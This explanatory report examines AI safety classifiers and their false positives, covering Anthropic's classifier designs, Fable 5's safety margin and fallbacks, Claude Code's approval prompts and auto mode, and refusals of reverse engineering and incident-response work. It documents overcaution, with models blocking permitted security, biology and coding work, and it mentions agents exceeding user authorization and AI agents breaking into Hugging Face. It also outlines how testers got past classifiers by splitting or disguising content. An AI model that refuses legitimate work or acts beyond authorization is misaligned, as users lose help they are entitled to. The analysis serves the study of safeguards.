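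An acceptable rate of over-refusal therefore differs greatly between subjects, and an average over 16 policy areas is a poor measure of whether a model correctly balances needless refusals against harmful answers. *H* must also include only the harm that the answer adds. If the same information is in any library, a refusal prevents less harm than the size of the danger suggests.

Mowshowitz makes a practical version of the argument in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, about the classifiers that send some Fable 5 requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. He estimates that this happens to something like 5% of a user's natural queries. He argues that Anthropic would not have released the stronger model without such safeguards, so the realistic alternative was using Opus for everything rather than a rate of 1%. He still wants the company to bring the rate down to 1% and then 0.1%.

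The argument holds for a safeguard that makes a release possible, if the developer could not have built a more accurate one in time. It does not justify refusing a question about a Python process, where *p* is practically zero and a better-trained model would answer.

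## Anthropic's safety classifiers from 2025 to 2026

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. The developer can move its threshold without changing the model it protects, much as an engineer moves the trip point of a shutdown function, whereas refusals that a model learns in training are hard to adjust afterwards. Anthropic has published figures for several versions of its classifiers since February 2025, and has made a claim about false positives for almost every version.

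### The first classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers cover questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their "constitution" is a written list of what is allowed, such as a recipe for mustard, and what is not, such as a recipe for mustard gas. Anthropic used Claude to generate a large set of requests and answers from this list, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. Anthropic also added harmless queries from a contractor to the training data to limit false positives.

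Anthropic first tested a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would make the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions in detail, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless queries and needed a lot of computing power, so Anthropic considered it impractical to deploy.

An updated version let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written attacks, compared with 86% for the unguarded model. It used 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals. This increase was not statistically significant, and the true increase could have been anywhere from zero to about twice that size.

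Anthropic ran the long human test on one version and measured the low refusal rate on another, so they can't be combined into one result. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public that February, four participants got answers to all eight of its questions, one of them with a universal method. The demonstration was easier in one way, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer counted. Even so, some of the prototype's strength may have come from refusing so much.

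### A cheap screen in front of an expensive one

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past the 2025 design by splitting up or disguising harmful content, so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous alone. The researchers replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. Testers then found fewer than half as many serious bypasses per attempt, but the new classifier took 50% more compute to run.

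To avoid running it on everything, the final design first screens all traffic with a linear probe. The probe is a simple formula that converts the model's internal calculations into a harmfulness score, and it adds almost no computation because the model makes those calculations anyway. When the score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier also scores the exchange. The system blocks the exchange only if a weighted average of the two scores is high enough, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

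Cunningham and colleagues tested this system alongside the live service on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the stronger classifier, which cleared about 99% of them, so the system would have refused about 0.05% of all queries. At the same threshold, the probe alone would have blocked about 5.5%.

The same figures explain the saving in compute. The first stage of an earlier cascade was a small classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade's compute per query was therefore 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.43 times that of running the stronger classifier on everything. With a probe that uses almost no compute, the figure falls to 0.055, a reduction by a factor of about eight, which matches the reported saving.

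The probe also needed protection against false trips, because it scores an answer piece by piece as the model writes, and a single flag stops the rest. A long answer therefore gives it thousands of chances to err. To reduce this risk, Cunningham and colleagues averaged its scores over 16 tokens in training and use a running average in operation. Filtering a pressure signal works the same way, but the delay does less harm here. It lets a few extra words through before a block, whereas delaying a pressure trip lets the pressure rise closer to what the pipe can withstand.

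| System | Cost relative to the 2025 design | Serious bypasses found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, as rebuilt for comparison | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading both sides | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small classifier first | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

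*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of this work, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the original system. But the 0.05% is the share of all production queries that the system flagged, including those it was right to flag, so it is an upper limit on the refusal rate for harmless queries. The 87% is relative to the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, which came from a small sample and counted conversations, each of which may contain many queries. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is 32%. The last row shows that adding the probe raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050% but greatly reduced the computation needed.

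The evidence on missed attacks is weaker than the rates suggest. If the final system were as easy to bypass as the 2025 design, testers would have found 3.7 serious bypasses on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The testers' skill and rewards also varied between rounds. The improvement is probably real, since every later system did better than the first, but the ranking of the later three is based on only eight bypasses in total.

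### Whether the second opinion is independent

Like the heater's 2oo2 valves, a cascade that blocks only when both stages agree does not filter out errors that the stages share. The heater calculation represents these shared errors by β.

Suppose the stronger classifier alone would block 0.1% of harmless queries, or 1,000 in a million. If its errors were independent of the probe's, only 5.5% of those 1,000 queries would reach it, and the pair would block 55. If it erred only on queries that the probe also flags, all 1,000 would reach it, and the first stage would save money without preventing any false blocks. The second case is more realistic for a harmless question about toxins, which looks suspicious for the same reason at both stages.

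Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This is encouraging, but they measured the correlation on attempted attacks, so it mainly concerns missed harm and does not show that the two stages make different mistakes on harmless queries. They also found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

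Averaging the scores can catch attacks that a strict vote would miss. If two detectors each independently miss 5% of attacks and both must agree to block, the pair misses almost 10%. With an average, a very high score from one can outweigh a doubtful score from the other. At the same refusal rate on test conversations, the probe and classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

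### 500 false blocks in a million

Suppose a classifier blocks 0.05% of harmless queries and, to choose a round figure, 90% of harmful ones. One million harmless queries then produce 500 false blocks. As with the general service and the one that attracts abuse, the share of blocks that are correct depends on how many harmful queries arrive with them:

| Harmful queries per million harmless ones | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
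|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | about 2% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 500 | about 64% |

The second row cannot describe the traffic of December 2025, because it implies 1,400 flagged queries per million, and the system flagged only 500 (0.05%). If the system detected 90% of harmful queries, at most one query in about 1,800 was harmful, and even that would require every flag to be correct. The real share of harmful queries is presumably far lower, so most of the flags were probably false.

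### Fable 5 and its safety margin

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use, but it has added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned these classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Fable passes a blocked request to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it, and notifies the user. This happened in under 5% of sessions.

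*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so a harmful one is less likely to slip past. The margin also protects against minor jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the harmless requests inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

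Anthropic later published the four tiers that its cybersecurity classifiers try to tell apart:

| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a margin |
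| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, incident response | Allow, though the margin catches some |

The second tier includes security assessments of safety instrumented systems. An engineer who asked whether an intruder could disable the heater's pressure trip would get an answer from the weaker model.

Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 harmless security requests and 100 harmful ones. With a narrow margin, it blocks 1,000 of the harmless requests and 90 of the harmful ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 10,000 harmless requests and 98 harmful ones. The wide margin therefore stops eight more harmful requests but blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 1,125 for each additional harmful request stopped. If a false block deprives the user of the entire value of an answer, the wide margin is worthwhile only if a harmful answer does more than 1,125 times as much damage as a harmless one does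 good.

If a blocked request falls back to a weaker model whose answer is worth 80% as much as the stronger model's, a false block loses only a fifth as much value as a refusal would. The wide margin is then worthwhile once the damage exceeds 225 times the value of the stronger model's answer. A developer with a good fallback can therefore justify a wider margin than one that refuses outright. The calculation should include only the extra damage that the stronger model makes possible, because an attacker also gets the weaker model's answer.

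The benefit depends on the fallback happening. According to the Fable 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026), a blocked request sent through the main programming interface does not fall back automatically by default. It stops with a coded reason, and the developer has to arrange a retry or switch the fallback on. Without either, a false block loses the full value of the answer, even though the margin is the same width.

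### The argument over broad blocks

At launch, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked almost everything on the subject. The company's main argument for not waiting for a more precise one, given in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), is that this would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. The better classifier arrived 59 days after launch, so the estimate seems fair, although access was suspended for nearly three weeks of that period.

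A second argument is that harmless and harmful biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine involves growing the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic expects skilled attackers to present their work as research of this kind. A classifier given only the conversation may be unable to tell legitimate research from an attack, and if so, better training won't remove all the false positives.

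Security workers objected that the blocks covered much more than the company had suggested. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable had automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. One practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that ordinary terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a publicly listed software flaw, frequently triggered the fallback. Anthropic classes incident response as benign in its tiers, so some of these blocks were mistakes by its own standard.

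In an odder case, Mowshowitz found that Fable would not answer questions about its own system card. He otherwise defends the broad blocks because the alternative was no Fable at all. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, handled his questions well, which supports Anthropic's point that a fallback is much better than a refusal. A fallback is less help to an incident responder who needs the stronger model during a break-in.

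The two sides can both be right about the numbers. If one session in 25 concerns security or biology, Fable could reroute every one of them and the overall rate would still be only 4%. An average over all users is a poor measure of the effect on people who work close to the dangerous subjects, and the safety margin burdens them most.

### More blocks in July, fewer in August and September

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier also flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for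 the increase.

The tradeoff looks poor by Anthropic's own account of the risk. The company said that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could write the one demonstration of an attack. If so, blocking the technique prevented almost no extra harm. The new classifier may still have been worthwhile if it helped persuade the government to lift the controls, but the benefit would then be restored access rather than fewer attacks.

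In August, by contrast, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to specify exempt harmless uses in more detail, retrained the classifier, and measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Fable now answers most questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework itself. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less than patients and students.

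At least 85% of the biology requests that the launch version rerouted in this test were ones that the August classifier allows. Unless the August classifier misses content that it should catch, no more than 15% of those rerouted requests were for content that Anthropic still wants to block.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same change as roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users. Logan Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as reporting "an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session" for users of its coding tool, Claude Code.

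Some interventions may be correct, so interventions and false positives can fall by different percentages. If 10 of every 100 interventions had been correct and all 10 remained, a 60% drop in interventions, from 100 to 40, would cut false positives by 67%, from 90 to 30. If the new classifier also misses some harmful requests that the old one caught, part of the drop is not an improvement.

Part of the reduction also comes from changing which requests are allowed. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but still blocks the search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be working from. Some requests that the earlier policy prohibited are now legitimate. This is similar to redefining a demand on a shutdown function, in that the number of trips falls even if the detector is no better at distinguishing cases.

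### Queries, sessions and missed harm

The Fable 5 launch figure counts every fallback, including justified ones (The Hacker News, 2026), so it is an upper limit on how many sessions false positives disrupted. The practitioner in SecurityBrief mistakenly called it "a roughly 5% false-positive rate"; the actual false positive rate is unknown.

Fable's 5% is a share of sessions and the earlier system's 0.05% is a share of queries, so the figures don't show that Fable blocks a hundred times as much. If each query has a 0.05% chance of a block, a session of 100 queries has a 4.9% chance of at least one, so the two classifiers could be equally sensitive if sessions are that long. If sessions average ten queries, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.5% of queries, ten times the earlier rate. Both calculations assume that blocks occur independently, but they cluster in certain sessions.

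All the figures on needless blocks are Anthropic's own. What it published about missed harm varies from one change to the next:

| Change | Effect on blocks | Published evidence on missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers | Refusals up 0.38 points | 4.4% of machine-written attacks succeeded |
| Two-stage system | 0.05% of queries refused | One serious bypass in 198,000 attempts |
| Fable 5 at launch | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | No progress on attack tasks when nobody tried to evade the classifiers |
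| July security classifier | More harmless coding flagged, no figure | Over 99% of uses of one technique blocked |
| August biology classifier | About 85% fewer fallbacks | A statement that it still generally triggers, no rate |
| Fable 5.1 security classifiers | About 60% fewer interventions | All or nearly all of a harmful test set flagged |

The August entry is the weakest. A reduction in fallbacks means little without a detection rate, since switching a classifier off would cut fallbacks by 100%. Anthropic does publish both kinds of result for Fable 5.1. Its classifiers received the maximum score on a set of harmful security examples and resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's did. They also blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. These results make it more plausible that the 60% reduction came mostly from better accuracy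 and a change of policy rather than from weaker protection.

For the test of defensive coding, Anthropic took real security-related sessions from two older models and used a language model to judge which were purely defensive. If that language model makes the same mistakes as the classifier, the test will leave out some of the harmless sessions that the classifier wrongly blocks.

Outside testers have mostly looked for harm that the classifiers miss. SC Media reports that a private bounty program for Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions without a successful jailbreak, while other hired testers found a handful. One of these testers took five days to get a working exploit from Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the classifiers before and after the July change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they are very strong. Testing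 for needless blocks would require no attack skills, since outsiders could run a large set of ordinary security and biology tasks and count the fallbacks.

### The restriction that users could not see

The secret limit on Fable 5's help with AI development applied to work such as building the software and hardware for training very large models. In the original system card, Anthropic wrote that this safeguard, unlike the others, "will not be visible to the user". Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog and not a strong source, reports that it affected about 0.03% of traffic.

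Anthropic's reason was that rivals might use Claude to build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's own without matching safeguards. That is an argument for limiting Claude, but not for hiding the limit. Hiding it makes it harder for a determined rival to find and work around, but also hides false positives. Users then can't report them, and the developer loses complaints it could use to find the safeguard's errors.

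On 11 June Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a classifier that passes such requests to an Opus model, and it removed the earlier description from its revised system card. Users of the web interface and the apps now see which model answered. The new classifier can be just as wrong as the old limit, but people can notice its mistakes and ask again elsewhere. The Context (2026) reports that users had argued over whether Fable announced its switches at all, which suggests that one hidden restriction made people doubt the visible ones too.

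### Different limits for different users

A single threshold applies equally to a hospital's security team and an anonymous account. Verified access lets the developer set a looser limit for people whose identity and work it has checked. At the launch in June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Mythos 5 as available to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program and has since added a Life Sciences Verification Program. Both give approved users more permissive safeguards in their field. The Context compares the cyber program with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

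Verifying users helps by lowering the base rate of harmful intent. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask for a certain exploit intends harm, and that a harmful answer does 2,000 times as much damage as a harmless answer does good. If a harmless answer is worth 1 unit, the expected damage per request is about 2 units, and the developer should block the request. If only one in 100,000 verified users intends harm, the expected damage falls to 0.02 units, and the developer should allow the same request. The developer can do this without improving the classifier, because verification adds information that the conversation doesn't contain.

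Verification has false positives too, because a student or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may be harmless but unable to prove it. An approved account can also be stolen. The Context objects that such programs make access to the best tools depend on being admitted. Access can also be delayed. When Fable 5.1 came out, the Cyber Verification Program did not yet cover Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic directed security professionals to the less capable Opus 5 in the meantime.

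### Does anyone set a ceiling in advance?

Cunningham and colleagues came closest to setting a limit in advance when, in their tests, they adjusted their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with a chatbot, and then measured how many attacks got through. A designer with a cap on false trips should work in the same order. However, they fixed the rate to compare the classifiers fairly. They did not promise it to users, and the paper contains no commitment by Anthropic to withdraw or retune a classifier that exceeds it in service.

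Anthropic's later announcements give no maximum rate of false positives. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said it would reduce false positives as quickly as it could, and in August it said it would keep refining the safeguards. The jailbreak framework that Anthropic drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners has five levels of severity for a bypass, from 0 to 4, but no scale for needless blocks. IEC 61511 has a similar imbalance, though it does require the designer to write down a limit on spurious trips.

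Incentives also encourage a developer to widen the margin when in doubt. A single reported bypass led the government to restrict the model within three days of its launch, whereas the extra false positives in July led only to complaints. A ceiling on the false positive rate, set beforehand, would give the developer's engineers a reason to look for a more accurate classifier before widening the margin.

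Checking such a ceiling would be fairly easy. If a system blocks 500 queries in a million, reviewers need to examine only those 500, count the harmless ones and divide by the million. Finding the missed attacks is much harder, because they are somewhere among the other 999,500 queries. Reviewers would have to measure security and biology separately from everything else, or a low average could again hide a field in which most requests fail. They would also need a rule on whether a deliberate block inside the safety margin counts as false. Anthropic called such blocks false positives in June, but the Fable 5.1 system card defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block", which could exclude those blocks from the count.

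## Coding agents and users who turn to less restricted tools

A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Many agents ask for permission before taking a risky action. When the action is harmless, the prompt is a false positive that takes up a few seconds of the user's time. The software records every answer, so approval prompts are useful for studying the cry-wolf effect seen in some of the hospital studies. When a classifier simply blocks a request, the user can't click past it but can take the work to another model.

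### Prompts that users nearly always approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the figure as 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 99 commands in 100 are safe, a user who judges every command correctly approves 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they are willing to say no, though people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

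An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The hospital researchers could not plant an emergency, so this is a more direct test of whether people stop reading. However, the testers had no code of their own to lose and may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic also does not report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the decline could partly reflect that people who click quickly get through more prompts. Even testers who had seen few prompts missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within a session explains only a small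 part of the failures.

Some approval prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

A reviewer who misses 86% of dangerous commands has a probability of failure on demand of 0.86, in the terms used for shutdown functions. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer stops one dangerous command in about 7,400 prompts. At five seconds per prompt, that is about ten hours of reviewing.

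Asking less often might protect the user better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. Suppose the first guard refers only half of the dangerous actions, but the reviewer reads each request properly and catches 90% of those. Together they stop 45% of dangerous actions. The second guard refers every dangerous action, but its reviewer catches only 5% of them. The 50% and 90% are invented, but the example shows how a less sensitive safeguard can be safer when a person has to act on it.

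### Users who turn the prompts off

Many users have stopped answering the permission prompts. Claude Code has an option, with "dangerously" in its name, that skips them all. Anthropic reported in an August post that 25% of interactive sessions started in this mode, and that 62% of users had either used it or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had let the agent act without asking.

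These counts do not establish that false alarms caused the bypassing. Someone who runs an agent overnight has to skip even justified prompts, because nobody will be there to answer them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

Some users who turn on automatic approval may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users more often turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent. An interruption can stop a mistake that takes many steps, but it comes too late for a single command that deletes a database.

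### What auto mode trades for fewer interruptions

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. For most other actions, a fast first stage gives a yes or no, with instructions to err toward blocking.
3. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it step by step and makes the decision.

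The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Size | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
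| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. The second stage then prevents nearly 800 false blocks for each additional dangerous action of the second kind that it allows. This is worthwhile only if a false block does more than about 1/800 as much harm as a missed dangerous action.

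A false block does little harm here because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. On average, false blocks would reach 20 after about 235 harmless actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

The 17% is the least certain figure in the table. It comes from nine misses out of 52, and the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

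In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, which makes it look far better than the testers. The result does not mean the classifier had improved since March, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the 52 real ones were often ambiguous. A developer who reads every command carefully might still do better than auto mode. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a person, and recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes themselves.

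Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. If the system flags auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the 2.4% would be low even if serious harm were equally common in both modes.

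It is difficult to judge a safeguard by how often it acts. The August post also reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode "is doing real work". But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, sessions with 26 harmless actions each would produce the same 10%, with every block a mistake.

Anthropic tested its own product and benefits commercially when agents run longer without stopping. It made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

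### Blocked reverse engineering and a banned account

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished program or device functions without its source code. It became a popular use of coding agents in autumn 2026, when people used them to repair abandoned gadgets and replace the software on their televisions. The agents then began to refuse such requests, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* collects complaints that Claude would not analyze a Windows crash file or remove unwanted software from a Samsung television.

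OpenAI went further in at least one case. On 23 October it disabled the account of a security researcher known as log4j, who had posted two days earlier about taking full control of their own Samsung television. According to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), the company's email gave only the label "Cyber Abuse". Log4j denies having used OpenAI's tools to look for vulnerabilities and claims to have lost about $500. OpenAI has not confirmed what triggered the ban, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a false positive. The company also publishes no figures on similar bans.

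Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied to the complaints on X and called the blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". Gogineni added that OpenAI has no rule against reverse engineering with Codex, its coding agent, and that a fix was coming. If he is right, most of these blocks were false positives by OpenAI's own standard, though "mostly" is one employee's description and not a count.

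His explanation does not cover Anthropic, which deliberately introduced at least one restriction. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) quotes an employee who said the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's instructions to stop it recreating other people's games. The employee invited users to send him any refusals that involved their own work.

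A ban also does far more damage than a blocked request. If a user makes 50 harmless requests a day, a mistaken month-long ban denies them as many answers as 1,500 false blocks. A false positive rate per request would count that ban at most once.

Matt Brown, principal consultant at Brown Fine Security, had run into similar restrictions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that he said overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in hardware and other models instead of relying entirely on commercial services. He had used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor on his propane tank.

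Running a model on one's own hardware removes the provider's blocks, though the model itself may still refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sent the same 200 prompts to 16 models and counted how often the provider returned no answer from the model at all. This happened for 9.5% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 and for 3% of prompts to versions of Claude Opus 4.6, but never with the open-weight models or most of OpenAI's.

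Some users who hit a block stay with the same provider. When Jarred Walton, a former Tom's Hardware writer, could no longer check his own software with Opus 5.5, he went back to Opus 4.8 and continued. Fable 5's fallback makes this kind of switch automatically.

### Security teams during an attack

The best-documented case of a switch comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team wanted a language model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried commercial models, which blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

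Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its account is specific and first-hand. The company also wrote that it was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

David Bianco of Cisco Talos argues more broadly in *The safety penalty* (2026) that each refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand while the attacker loses no time. Talos sells incident response services, so it gains when companies worry about their readiness. Bianco also writes that changing models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face does not report a delay, and says only that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days. The blocked requests must have taken some time, but nobody has published how much.

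*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a second case, in which Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused to help the writer's team scan its own product, OpenWorker, for security flaws. The team has its own open tool to promote. The letter and Bianco's article both retell the Hugging Face story, so the three accounts cover only two incidents.

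While disabling a pressure trip leaves everyone near the plant unprotected the next time pressure rises dangerously, a harmless user who moves to a less restricted model puts hardly anyone at risk, because the safeguard existed to stop other people from doing harm. The model's provider loses a customer and some ability to notice later misuse of the account. The move weakens safety more if the new tool also lacks protection against the agent's own mistakes, such as a check before it deletes files.

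### How many people switch?

No published survey or usage data appears to show how many users switch models because of refusals. The nearest measurement is by Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this randomness as a natural experiment and compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

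The study had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so the results may not carry over to current models. The prompts also came from the riskier part of the traffic, and some of the refusals were surely justified. The main limitation is that a user who stops writing may have gone to a competitor, opened a new conversation or given up.

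Developers whose programs depend on a model seem slow to change providers. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source projects that had to replace a model because its provider was withdrawing it. Of the 2,236 replacements that named a new model, only 8% went to a different provider, and developers who reported that something had broken were no more likely to switch. These developers were not reacting to refusals, and one person can change chatbots more easily than a team can rebuild software. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that everyone who posts an angry complaint will switch providers.

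Total usage also can't show whether users switch tools because of restrictions. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that use of open-weight and Chinese models rose sharply in the 18 months after January 2025, while use of closed models kept growing. Price could explain much of the rise. Running one standard set of evaluations cost $712 with GLM-5.2 and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5.

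Two interested parties claim that restrictions drive people away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. His business grows when customers use several models. In a survey by the security vendor Check Point (2026), 42% of respondents said that employees bypass controls that slow them down, but the question was about companies' own rules for AI, not refusals by a model.

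A developer could use its own records to measure how many people stop using the service because of false positives. It would compare accounts whose harmless requests scored just above the blocking threshold with accounts whose harmless requests scored just below it. The two groups should be alike except for the block, so a difference in how much they use the service a month later would be due to the block.
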